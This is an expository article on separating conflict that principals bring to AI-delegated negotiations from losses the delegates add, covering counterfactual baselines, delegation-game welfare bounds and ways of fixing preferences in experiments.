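# Counterfactual baselines for attributing multi-agent outcomes to AI delegates or their principals

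## Conflict that principals bring and conflict that delegation adds

People and companies have begun to use AI agents to negotiate prices, schedules and shared budgets, often with the other side's agent. When the result is bad for the people concerned, they may have wanted incompatible things from the start, or the agents may have prevented a settlement the people could have reached themselves. To find out which, researchers keep the people and their wishes fixed, change who or what acts for them, and see how much the result changes.

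In a hypothetical house sale, the owner's agent opens at $260,000 and comes down to $240,000, while the buyer's agent starts at $200,000 and goes up to $220,000. Neither moves again, and the talks end.

The same transcript of a failed sale could come from either of two situations. In the first, the owner would not sell below $240,000 and the buyer could not go above $220,000, so no price suited both. In the second, the owner would have taken $225,000 and the buyer would have paid $235,000, so any price in between would have left both better off, but the agents failed to agree on one. The limits in the second case come from a test sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of how language models bargain.

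### Principals, delegates and outcomes

A *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests are at stake and for whom an agent acts. A *delegate* is an AI agent that acts for one principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal negotiating agents, describes a user who delegates as handing over private information, a stake in the result and the authority to make binding commitments. The user also gives *instructions*, which may differ from what the user wants. For example, an owner can say "nothing under $240,000" but be willing to accept less. The *outcome* is what the principals end up with, scored by the principals' preferences, not by how the delegates rate their own performance.

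*Inherited conflict* is the part of a bad outcome that remains when the same principals meet without the delegates under study. The *delegation effect* is the outcome with delegates minus the outcome when the same principals act for themselves.

Suppose a workable price did exist, and the owner and the buyer would have settled at $230,000 if they had negotiated directly. Each would have gained $5,000, for a *joint gain* (the sum of what the principals gain over having no agreement) of $10,000. The delegates reached no agreement, so the delegation effect is minus $10,000. But the owner and the buyer might have been just as unwilling to compromise. In that case the delegation effect is zero and the whole loss is inherited, even though a workable price existed.

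*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, explains why bargainers of any kind miss good deals. Someone who does not know the other side's limit has to weigh a better price against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes both sides push too far. More capable AI may not remove this problem, because it comes from the incentive to hold out. So even if a workable price existed, the people themselves might not have found it.

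### Four ideas from game theory

*Utility* is a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes a person prefers. For the owner it can be the price minus $225,000, and for the buyer $235,000 minus the price. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators, scores buyers and sellers by this rule. Both utilities are in dollars, so they share a scale. Most preferences have no such shared scale. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that multiplying a person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change the preferences they represent. A sum of several people's utilities therefore depends on the scales chosen for them.

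The *disagreement point* is what each principal gets if they reach no agreement. Here the owner keeps the house, the buyer keeps the money, and both score zero. Outside offers can change the disagreement point. If a second buyer offers $232,000, the owner has no reason to take less from the first, so the range of workable prices shrinks from $225,000–$235,000 to $232,000–$235,000.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which no principal can gain without another losing. Every price from $225,000 to $235,000 is on it, because changing the price helps one side at the other's expense. Walking away is not on it, because both could do better with a sale. But if the owner needs at least $240,000 and the buyer will pay at most $220,000, walking away is on the frontier, because any sale would leave at least one of them worse off.

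A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium can be wasteful. Suppose a buyer and an owner name prices simultaneously, and the sale goes through only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the owner's. If the buyer names $225,000 and the owner $235,000, there is no sale, and neither can gain by changing only their own price, because whoever gives way gets at best a deal at their own limit. Both naming $230,000 is also an equilibrium, and in that one the sale goes through. So two skilled delegates, each faithful to its principal, can deadlock even though neither made a mistake it could have fixed alone.

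### What a transcript leaves out

An agent's offers in a negotiation do not reveal the limits of what it would accept. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargain over the use of a road, and one negotiation stays deadlocked for all five rounds while both sides keep giving reasons. Because the agents' internal targets in these experiments could differ from the claims they made to each other, a reader cannot tell from the deadlock what either side would have accepted.

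Inferring a principal's wishes from an agent's behaviour is no safer. An agent that holds its offer at $240,000 may be a skilled agent whose principal needs $240,000 or a clumsy one whose principal would take $225,000. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues.

The share of negotiations ending without a deal in which one was possible also depends on the delegate and on the mix of cases. Nobody knows that mix outside a test, but Zhang and colleagues did because they wrote the cases. Each model faced 1,800 negotiations against a scripted opponent. In 1,200 of them some price suited both sides, and in the other 600 none did. The tested agent represented no actual person, only a price limit that the researchers had set. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, closed 52.2% of the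 possible deals, while the other twelve models closed at least 95%. The models almost never agreed to a price when none suited both sides. These rates imply that a deal was possible in about 49% of the negotiations that GPT-4o-mini ended without one, compared with a little over 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

An impasse does not prove that the delegate bargained poorly, even when a workable price is known to have existed. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) counts an impasse as a "search failure" whenever an acceptable deal existed, but notes that this label covers both weak search and too few turns to search in.

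Agents can also miss possible gains when they sign a contract. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served separate principals. In the contract negotiations, both sides filed matching, valid agreements 175 times, and 73 of those agreements produced less joint gain than was possible. They also found that the same act can be good or bad. An agent that withholds information may be protecting its principal's position or covering something up, and no score can distinguish the two without a reference outcome for the scenario.

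Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In their example, a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack through responses from outside services. Such responses also accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, so that high share is not evidence of a weakness in how agents treat them. In the same way, inherited conflict will look like the usual cause of deadlock in a sample full of buyers and sellers with no price in common.

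Pakhomov and Nijkamp's remedy is to restore the agent's situation at some point, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. This is easy to get wrong. They restored saved copies of 24 situations in which the agent's tools sometimes failed at random. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did, although the copies were identical byte for byte. The copies had left out the random-number generator's position. Once the researchers saved that too, every run matched. A comparison that is supposed to change only the delegate therefore has to keep the random events the same or average over many runs.

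Most attribution work looks for the step that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a single step and measures how much the distribution of final outcomes shifts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that analysts may reasonably pick different steps of the same failed run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the agent that caused an outcome from the person who authorised the action, and adds a case in which no step is decisive because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. All three papers deal with steps and agents inside a run, but determining whether the owner and the buyer would have quarrelled anyway requires considering a run without delegates.

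### Three baselines

A *counterfactual baseline* is the outcome the same principals would have had under a stated alternative to the delegates. The record of a single negotiation doesn't show that outcome. More generally, Sourbut and colleagues note that measuring ability means comparing results with better and worse alternatives, which may never appear in the data if the agents' abilities never change. Three baselines are the most useful.

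- The *direct-play baseline* is the outcome when the principals negotiate or act for themselves, and it answers whether delegation left them better or worse off.
- The *ideal baseline* is an outcome that researchers compute from the principals' preferences, such as the largest joint gain or a bargaining solution (a rule for choosing one point on the Pareto frontier), and it answers whether anything better was possible.
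- The *shared-agent baseline* is the outcome when a single agent serves all the principals at once, and it answers whether dividing the work among separate delegates cost them anything.

For the house sale, the ideal baseline is enough to choose between the two opening explanations. Only direct play gives evidence about whether the owner and the buyer would have reached the workable price on their own.

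A comparison with direct play can also favour the delegates. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with private chip values that the researchers assigned. In different games the players had access to an AI that suggested moves, one that commented on their moves, or one that could make the moves for them. Only access to the last raised the groups' total gain significantly above the level without AI, a benefit that an evaluation looking only for damage would have missed.

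### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify failed interactions by how far the agents' objectives agree. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Sharing an objective means having identical preferences over outcomes, as teammates do when they win or lose together; two agents that both want the only prize do not share one. *Conflict* is any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the agents' objectives partly overlap and partly clash. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery. The definition excludes fully opposed objectives, because in that case no agent can gain except at another's expense.

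Under this definition, the house sale with no workable price is not a conflict, because walking away was on the frontier. Inherited conflict is a broader notion that includes any bad result the principals would have had without the delegates, including being unable to both get what they wanted.

The kind of failure and its source are separate questions, as a driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Everyone wanted the emergency vehicle to get through, so this is miscoordination. Its source depends on who is in the cars. If the passengers are an American and an Indian who would have pulled to opposite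 sides had they been driving, the failure is inherited from them. If they are neighbours who would both have pulled to the right but bought cars with different training, delegation created the failure.

Conflict, too, can come from the principals or from delegation. The owner and the buyer who hide their limits and lose the sale could have done the same without AI delegates. Hammond and colleagues also imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Diners already wanted to keep their options open, but few would have spent an afternoon phoning restaurants to do it. If many people use such assistants, the resulting shortage of tables comes from the delegation.

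### The cost of a wrong attribution

One mistake is to respond to deadlocks caused by the principals' own conflict by training the delegates to close more deals. Where no price suited both sides, the only way to close is to sell the house for less than the owner will accept or buy it for more than the buyer can pay. Zhang and colleagues count every such agreement as an error for this reason, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* makes the related point that an agent can close every deal and still violate every duty it owes its user. The retraining would do harm without resolving the disagreement. Hammond and colleagues concede that when principals are badly at odds, agents that serve them faithfully can do less to improve the result.

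The opposite mistake is to blame the people for a conflict their agents caused. The owner and the buyer part without a deal, each convinced that the other was greedy, and neither gets any of the $10,000 they could have shared. The fault remains in the agents and recurs in the next sale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement, notes that automated bargaining can extend to supplier relationships too small for a firm to negotiate individually, and that this multiplies systematic errors as well as gains.

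A simulated clinic shows how easy this second mistake can be to make. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each urgent patient a separate agent and filled the calendar in advance, so every urgent booking meant moving someone's routine appointment. This looks like a clash of interests between patients competing for too few slots. With Claude Opus 5 as the delegate, 70.5% of cases ended well, meaning that the urgent patient had a booking by the deadline and the displaced patient had a new one. Adding three instructions, including a rule against passing urgent patients off to anything other than a same-day visit, raised the share to 95.3%. The patients and the full calendar were the same, so about five in six of the original failures were not due to a shortage of slots.

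## How the theory of delegation games divides a loss

In the clinic, researchers separated the shortage of slots from the agents' mistakes by changing the instructions and rerunning the same cases. Sourbut and colleagues divide a loss by calculation instead. They start from a list of every possible outcome and its numerical value to each person, then work out how much of the loss even the best delegates could not have avoided.

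In a *delegation game*, each principal has one delegate, and only the delegates act. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs. The *agent game* contains the delegates' payoffs, which describe the outcomes they steer towards. The *principal game* contains the principals' payoffs, which describe what the same outcomes are worth to them. If every delegate pursues exactly what its principal wants, the two games are identical.

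### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 points to congestion on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In the first case, the passengers want exactly what their cars pursue, so these scores are also the passengers' payoffs.

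Sourbut and colleagues define the group's *welfare* as its average payoff. *Ideal welfare* is what the average would be if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. Each passenger's favourite is to be alone on the autobahn, worth 6, so ideal welfare is 6. No choice of routes achieves this, because they cannot both be alone there. *Maximal welfare* is the highest average that any available outcome achieves. Here it is 4, reached with one car on each road and payoffs of 6 and 2.

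*Achieved welfare* is the average that results from what the delegates do. Each car does better on the autobahn, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both therefore take the autobahn, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each passenger gets 3.

The passengers end up 3 points below the ideal. Two of those points are ideal minus maximal welfare, the cost of opposed preferences, and no delegate could have saved them. The remaining point is maximal minus achieved welfare, the cost of how the delegates played. (The names invite confusion here. The ideal baseline defined earlier is an outcome the principals could actually reach, so its counterpart in this theory is maximal welfare.)

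Calling that last point a blunder would be harsh. If the cars must settle on one fixed pair of routes, sending both down the autobahn is on the Pareto frontier, since moving either car to the beachfront lowers its passenger's payoff from 3 to 2. Both passengers gain only if the cars can use something like a daily coin toss to decide which one takes the autobahn, which gives each passenger 4 on average. The cars would also have to honour the toss, and the loser would have an incentive not to.

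### Passengers with preferences of their own

The passengers in the paper don't share their cars' payoffs. The table gives both sets, with the first car's or passenger's payoff first.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Average | Passengers' payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
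| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

These two passengers both like it best when the first takes the beachfront and the second the autobahn, so ideal and maximal welfare are both 5 and opposed preferences cause no loss. The cars still both head for the autobahn, which leaves the passengers with an average of 2.5, and all of that loss comes from how the cars played.

A comparison with direct play would probably lead to the same conclusion. Whatever the other does, the first passenger never does worse by taking the beachfront, and the second never does worse by taking the autobahn. If they had driven themselves and chosen these routes, they would have reached 5, so the delegation effect is minus 2.5 on average.

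The two methods give different results for the passengers who share their cars' payoffs. If they had driven themselves, they would have had the same reasons to take the autobahn and might well have ended up with the same 3 points. The delegation effect would then be zero, but the cost of play would still be 1 point, because it is measured from the best available outcome, which people acting for themselves may also miss.

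### Four ways to measure what went wrong

A car can take the wrong road because it has the wrong objective or because it pursues its objective badly. Two cars can fail together for the same two kinds of reason, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

- *Individual alignment* (IA) compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's. Because the scale of a utility is arbitrary, the researchers first shift each list of payoffs to a common centre and divide it by its overall size. IA is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled lists, so identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0.
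- *Individual capability* (IC) is how near a delegate comes to its best reply to what the others are doing, on a scale from its worst possible reply to its best. If the other car is on the autobahn, joining it pays 3 and the beachfront pays 2. A car that picks the autobahn nine times in ten averages 2.9 and scores 0.9.
- *Collective alignment* (CA) compares each player with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's welfare. CA is 1 minus the average distance, with more weight on players who have more at stake. It reaches 1 only if all the players have identical preferences.
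- *Collective capability* (CC) is the part of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and maximal welfare that the delegates can be relied on to close. Two cars that always crowd the autobahn score 0, and two that reliably take turns on it score 1. It makes no difference whether they manage this through promises, conversation, norms or institutions.

The paper calculates the cars' alignment scores using the largest difference between two lists as the distance. The first car scores 1/3 for individual alignment, because it most wants the autobahn to itself while its passenger would rather be on the beachfront. The second scores 5/6, and the cars' collective alignment is 1/3. Neither kind of capability can be computed from the payoffs alone, because both depend on how the cars drive.

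The four measures are independent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if any three are held fixed, a game can be found that gives the fourth any chosen value. A good score for obedience is therefore not evidence of a good score for cooperation.

### The two bounds

The theory connects these measures to the two parts of the loss. For the cost of opposed preferences, the result (Proposition 7 in the paper) is:

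W₊ − W⋆ ≤ (K/n) × (M₁ + … + Mₙ) × (1 − CA)

W₊ is the principals' ideal welfare, W⋆ is their maximal welfare, and n is the number of principals. M₁ is the size of the first principal's stake, the number that the rescaling divided out, and M₂ to Mₙ are the same for the other principals. K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance, and CA is the principals' collective alignment. In words, principals who want similar things can lose only a little when they can't all have their way.

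For passengers who share their cars' payoffs, each stake is 3, K is 1 and CA is 1/3. The bound is 2, which equals the gap between 6 and 4. For the paper's own passengers, the stakes are 1 and 3 and CA is 5/8, so the bound is 0.75, although the true gap is zero. These passengers agree about the best outcome but rank the others differently, and CA reflects that difference too.

The cost of play has a longer formula, Theorem 1:

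W⋆ − W ≤ (4K/n) × [M₁(1 − IA₁) + … + Mₙ(1 − IAₙ)] + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

W is the principals' achieved welfare, and the lowercase symbols refer to the delegates' own welfare. Of these, w⋆ is the maximum, w₀ is the value in the worst equilibrium among faultless delegates, and wₑ is the value in the worst equilibrium among delegates that make errors as large as their individual capability allows. The first term covers delegates whose goals differ from their principals'. Inside the second pair of square brackets, w₀ − wₑ covers individual errors and the rest covers failure to cooperate. The number r converts welfare from the delegates' scale to the principals'.

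R corrects for conversion rates that differ between principals. Suppose one passenger cares slightly about an empty autobahn and the other cares a great deal, but their cars treat the two wishes as equally strong. Perfectly cooperative cars could then give the autobahn to the passenger who cares only slightly. That outcome is on the Pareto frontier but does not maximise the passengers' total welfare. Sourbut and colleagues plotted 100,000 simulated games and found that uneven conversion rates could leave principals worse off even when the delegates were fully aligned and had maximised their own welfare.

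Theorem 1 is exact for the passengers who share their cars' payoffs. The cars are aligned and make no individual errors, so the only term left is the failure to cooperate, which is 1. For the paper's own passengers, the bound is about 3.67, while the actual loss is 2.5. About 2.33 of the bound comes from misalignment. The other 1.33 is split between failed cooperation and R. Failed cooperation accounts for between 1/3 and 1 of it, depending on r, which can be anything from 1/3 to 1. The terms are upper limits on a loss, so it would be a mistake to read them as shares of it.

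The principals' results can also vary widely for the same level of cooperation among their delegates. In one of the paper's calculations, the cars get exactly halfway from their equilibrium to their best joint result. The passengers' average can then range from 2.75 to about 4.56, out of a possible 5, depending on which mix of routes the cars use.

### Simulated games and estimates from data

Sourbut and colleagues tested the bounds on randomly generated games. They held three measures at 0.9 while varying the fourth, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Low collective alignment among the principals capped their welfare even when everything else was nearly perfect. The same relationships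 held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser.

The researchers set the players' capabilities in these games and then averaged over the outcomes that those capabilities permit. The simulations check the mathematics. No AI system played any of the games, so the results don't show how well any real delegate cooperates.

Measuring a real delegate means estimating the four quantities from observed behaviour. The researchers tried this on 100 random games of various sizes, using sampled outcomes and everyone's payoffs. Alignment was far easier to infer than capability because it requires only payoffs, which were in the data. Capability is harder because observing how delegates perform together doesn't reveal how each would perform alone, or vice versa. A language model doesn't come with a list of payoffs, so inferring its alignment would be harder in practice.

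Given observations of both kinds and utilities that are never negative, Sourbut and colleagues can at least put an upper bound on capability. For collective capability, the bound is the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest. If an observer follows the two cars for a year and their average payoff varies between 3 and 4, the bound is 0.75. But the cars' actual collective capability would be zero if they could be relied on for no more than 3, the equilibrium level.

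### Faithful delegates in a prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Sourbut and colleagues use this game to prove that delegates can have exactly the same preferences as their principals, make no individual mistakes, and still produce almost the worst possible result.

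For example, say each principal gets 0.99 if both delegates cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other delegate does, defecting gets a delegate's principal 0.01 more, so both defect, and welfare is 0.01 when it could have been 0.99. Shrinking the 0.01 and raising the 0.99 to match brings the loss as close as one likes to the whole range from worst to best.

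Ideal welfare in this game is 1, so opposed preferences reduce welfare by 0.01 and the play reduces it by 0.98. Individual alignment and individual capability are both perfect, so in the theory almost all of the loss is due to collective capability, which is zero.

If the two principals had played for themselves and also defected, they would have got 0.01 each, so the delegation effect is zero and the loss is inherited. If they would have cooperated, the delegates reduced each principal's payoff by 0.98. The theory's calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't include how the principals would have played.

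What people do in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In games played once, the best predictor of cooperation was an index of the risk a player takes by cooperating alone. In games repeated a fixed number of times, it was an index of the temptation to defect against someone who cooperates. In the version above, the risk and the temptation are both only 0.01, while mutual cooperation would add 0.98. Many people would probably cooperate, so a baseline in which the principals play directly would attribute much of the loss to the delegates. If the temptation were high enough, the same two delegates, making the same choice, might do no worse than their principals.

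It also matters whether the players can talk first. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting again before every round added less than one percentage point. With communication, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human partner. GPT-5.2 was an opponent and not anyone's delegate, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of delegation. But it suggests that the outcome of a direct-play baseline could be far better if the principals can talk. If the principals can talk and the delegates can't, comparing them partly measures the effect of talking.

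One way of modelling cooperation implies that the delegates did nothing wrong, since defecting is the only sensible choice in a true prisoner's dilemma. It would treat a shared signal, for example, as part of the rules, so delegates that had one would be playing a different, easier game. Sourbut and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it because it mixes up how far the players' preferences agree with how well the players work together.

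That is a fair reason, but the choice makes responsibility harder to assign, because collective capability includes the institutions around the delegates as well as the delegates' skill. Two excellent negotiators with no way to make a binding promise can score zero, and so can two poor ones who fail to use an available contract. Retraining might help the poor negotiators, but the excellent ones need a contract.

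Similar preferences don't prevent large losses either. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two people each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Each does better by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, the players' preferences become almost identical while the loss approaches the whole range. Small individual errors can cause equally large losses. In some games, faultless play gives everyone their favourite outcome, but a slight lapse by each player can leave them all near their worst.

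### How the split depends on scales and outcomes

Unless the payoffs share a scale, as dollars do, the division of the loss depends on the scales chosen for them, because welfare is a sum of utilities. In the example where passengers share their cars' payoffs, multiplying the first passenger's payoffs by three doesn't change that passenger's preferences, and both cars still take the autobahn. But ideal welfare is now 12, maximal welfare 10 and achieved welfare 6, so the share of the loss that opposed preferences account for falls from two thirds to one third.

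Ideal welfare also depends on which outcomes are listed. In the house sale, if the list contains only the workable prices from $225,000 to $235,000, each side's best outcome is a gain of $10,000, so ideal welfare is $10,000 and maximal welfare is $5,000. Extending the list to prices from $215,000 to $245,000 raises each side's best outcome to a gain of $20,000, at a price the other would refuse. The loss from opposed preferences then triples from $5,000 to $15,000, although the owner and the buyer have not changed. The loss from the failed talks is $5,000 with either list, so it is the more robust of the two figures.

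Principals never move in a delegation game. Sourbut and colleagues leave games in which principals can act to future work, and they set aside how principals might choose delegates in response to each other's choices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* also has only the delegates play, but it lets principals change their delegates' instructions. The question is whether they can do so with a guarantee that no principal ends up worse off.

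For this reason the theory cannot measure a benefit from delegating. Loss is maximal welfare minus achieved welfare, so it is never below zero. Yet *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when a programmed agent acted for them. If two delegates recover $8,000 of a possible $10,000 and their principals would have recovered $5,000, delegation leaves the principals $3,000 better off, but the cost of play is still positive.

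## Holding the principals' preferences fixed

A $3,000 gain can be attributed to delegation only if the principals wanted the same things with and without the delegates. If the owner would have accepted $225,000 when negotiating in person but needed $232,000 by the time the delegates met, the results could differ even if delegation had no effect.

An evaluator can hold preferences, information and instructions constant separately. In the house sale, the owner's limit of $225,000 is a preference, news of a second buyer is information, and "nothing under $240,000" is an instruction. A delegate that hasn't heard about the second buyer may sell for too little even if it has the right limit and follows its instructions.

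### Induced values

The most exact way to fix people's preferences is to give each participant a table of payoffs and pay them real money according to it. Smith (1976) set out this method, known as *induced value*, in *Experimental economics*. In a laboratory house sale, for example, the participant playing the owner could earn $1 for every $1,000 of the price above $225,000, and the one playing the buyer could earn $1 for every $1,000 below $235,000. Neither would earn anything without a sale.

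The method depends on the participant's right to collect. Smith writes that without it, a participant has no more reason to buy the experimental good than an investor has to buy Chrysler shares with no claim on the company's earnings.

The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues held participants' preferences fixed by letting them keep whatever surplus they earned beyond the starting value of their chips. The delegate's prompt contained its user's chip values and only one instruction, to maximise surplus, so there was very little room for it to misinterpret what the user wanted. An evaluator can check this by reading the logged prompt and then asking the delegate to choose between pairs of hypothetical trades. The second step is useful because a model can have the right values and still add them up wrongly. To check that participants understand the payoffs, the evaluator can ask them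 to calculate their earnings from a few sample trades before and after the game.

Participants given a payoff table may still have other motives, such as enjoying winning, avoiding boredom, or caring what the other players earn. In the chip games, the AI's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own, but players who were free to change or ignore them often did. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to risk-averse social norms. If they are right, the players wanted something besides chip value, and the delegate did better partly by disregarding it. If the players just misjudged the trades, the delegate's advantage was real. The chip totals are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

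The other drawback is that the researchers invent the conflict. Experiments with induced values can show how delegates handle an owner and a buyer whose limits are $10,000 apart, but not how often real owners and buyers are in that position.

### Written requests from simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person from a written profile. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that several people share, gives each simulated participant a private profile with a goal, a persona, a voice and a level of authority. The participants run separately, and each remembers only the speech it could have heard while present, so one user's private wishes cannot leak into another's replies.

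A fixed script would give every agent the same words, but it couldn't answer questions. The users in *μ-Bench* can clarify a constraint or object to an unauthorised action, but this means that two agents facing the same profile may receive different information. For example, an agent that doesn't ask about the budget may never learn what it is. Asking good questions is part of a delegate's job, so a comparison of whole delegates should leave this difference in. A comparison of bargaining skill alone should give every agent the full profile at the start. Even then, an agent may have to work out how much each wish matters, as with the simulated users of Paliskara and colleagues, who convey importance only through deadlines and consequences.

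The simulator can also drift from its profile. If the profile caps spending at $50 and the simulated user approves $70 without objection, the preferences have changed and the evaluator should discard the run. Asking the simulator the same few questions at the start and end of each run will catch some of this drift. To know what the delegate had been told, the evaluator needs a log of everything the user disclosed before each decision.

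Simulated users are inexpensive and can make requests in ordinary language, but no real person has the preferences in their profiles. In a direct-play baseline, the simulator would negotiate for itself, so the baseline would compare one AI system with another and could not show whether people would have done better without delegates.

### Preferences elicited from real people

Real principals already have preferences, which the evaluator has to discover. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give two reasons why an agent may get a person's preferences wrong. People may be unable to state them fully or consistently (for example, nobody can rank the whole Netflix catalogue), or the agent may misinterpret what they state. The researchers expect better models to reduce misinterpretation, but people may still struggle to state what they want.

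In one study, workers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, wrote down what kinds of task they liked. One enjoyed games and puzzles but refused anything that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model could use this description to rank the available tasks. It could also infer that the worker would dislike recording video, which is a reasonable guess that only the worker can confirm.

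Scoring a delegate requires a record of the person's preferences that the delegate has not seen. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), for example, participants ranked ten books, and an agent ranked the same books after a five-minute chat. The agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. People should also repeat part of their ranking later. If their two rankings disagree on a fifth of the pairs, no delegate can be expected to match them on every pair.

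An evaluator can partly separate the two problems by showing the principals the delegate's summary of their preferences. Anything they correct may be a misreading. If they approve the summary but the delegate still ranks outcomes differently from them, either the principals left something out or the delegate misapplied it.

Eliciting preferences can also change them. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices a buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and points this out. The buyer may then realise that natural light matters more than the extra bedroom on the original list. The house the buyer now prefers would look like a failure if scored against that list. An evaluator who elicits preferences before and after the assistant's comment can score the outcome against both sets and report both results.

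Rankings also do not show how much someone prefers one book to another, so they cannot be added up into a joint gain.

Interviews tend to mix preferences with instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents traded people's belongings, participants told Claude which items they were selling, their asking prices and the negotiating style they wanted. Those answers shaped each agent's prompt. But an asking price is a bargaining position, and the seller may be willing to accept less.

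### Instructions harsher than the principal's wishes

Suppose the owner and the buyer negotiate many similar sales in person and achieve an average joint gain of $8,000 out of a possible $10,000. Delegates who know their principals' true limits achieve $7,000. Then the owner, who would accept $225,000, tells the delegate to refuse anything under $240,000. The buyer cannot pay more than $235,000, so every sale fails and the joint gain is zero.

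The delegation effect with these instructions is minus $8,000. The run with true limits shows that the delegates' bargaining accounts for $1,000 of the loss and the owner's instruction for the other $7,000. Without that run, an evaluator might blame the whole loss on poor bargaining. Retraining the owner's delegate to bargain better would recover none of the $7,000 as long as it obeyed the instruction. An evaluator who gave the delegates only true limits would find the $1,000 loss but miss the $7,000 caused by the instruction.

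If negotiating in person, the owner might also have said "nothing under $240,000" and then lowered the price when the buyer started to leave. In that case, the delegate mistook an opening position for a limit. An evaluator should ask what the owner meant by the instruction before counting it as the owner's choice.

But a principal can also give a harsh instruction deliberately, and it can work. If the owner's delegate can accept nothing under $234,000 and the buyer's side knows this, the buyer does better to pay $234,000 than to walk away. The owner then gains $9,000 instead of $5,000 and the buyer gains $1,000, so the joint gain is still $10,000. If the buyer has told their own delegate to pay no more than $226,000, there is no sale and neither side gains anything.

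### Strategic delegation

*Strategic delegation* means choosing an agent, or its instructions, for the effect on the other side. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer's position. The agent may have instructions that are hard or impossible to change, as when a legislature limits what its government's negotiators can offer, or it may have interests of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

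Both methods work only if the other side knows about them, and there is a risk that both sides will use them. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and can each make a binding final offer by signing it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible offers and lose the sale.

Vickers (1985) applied the idea to companies in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm has to itself. Entry pays only if the incumbent doesn't fight it. Once the newcomer has entered, fighting costs the incumbent more than sharing the market, so a profit-maximising incumbent can't credibly threaten to fight. But if the incumbent's owner has put in charge a manager known to care more about market share than profit, the newcomer may stay out. The owner then earns more profit than they would have with a profit-maximising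 manager.

### Two firms and their managers

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out what happens when competing owners each set their manager's incentives. Two owners who care only about profit each decide how much their manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and decide how much to produce.

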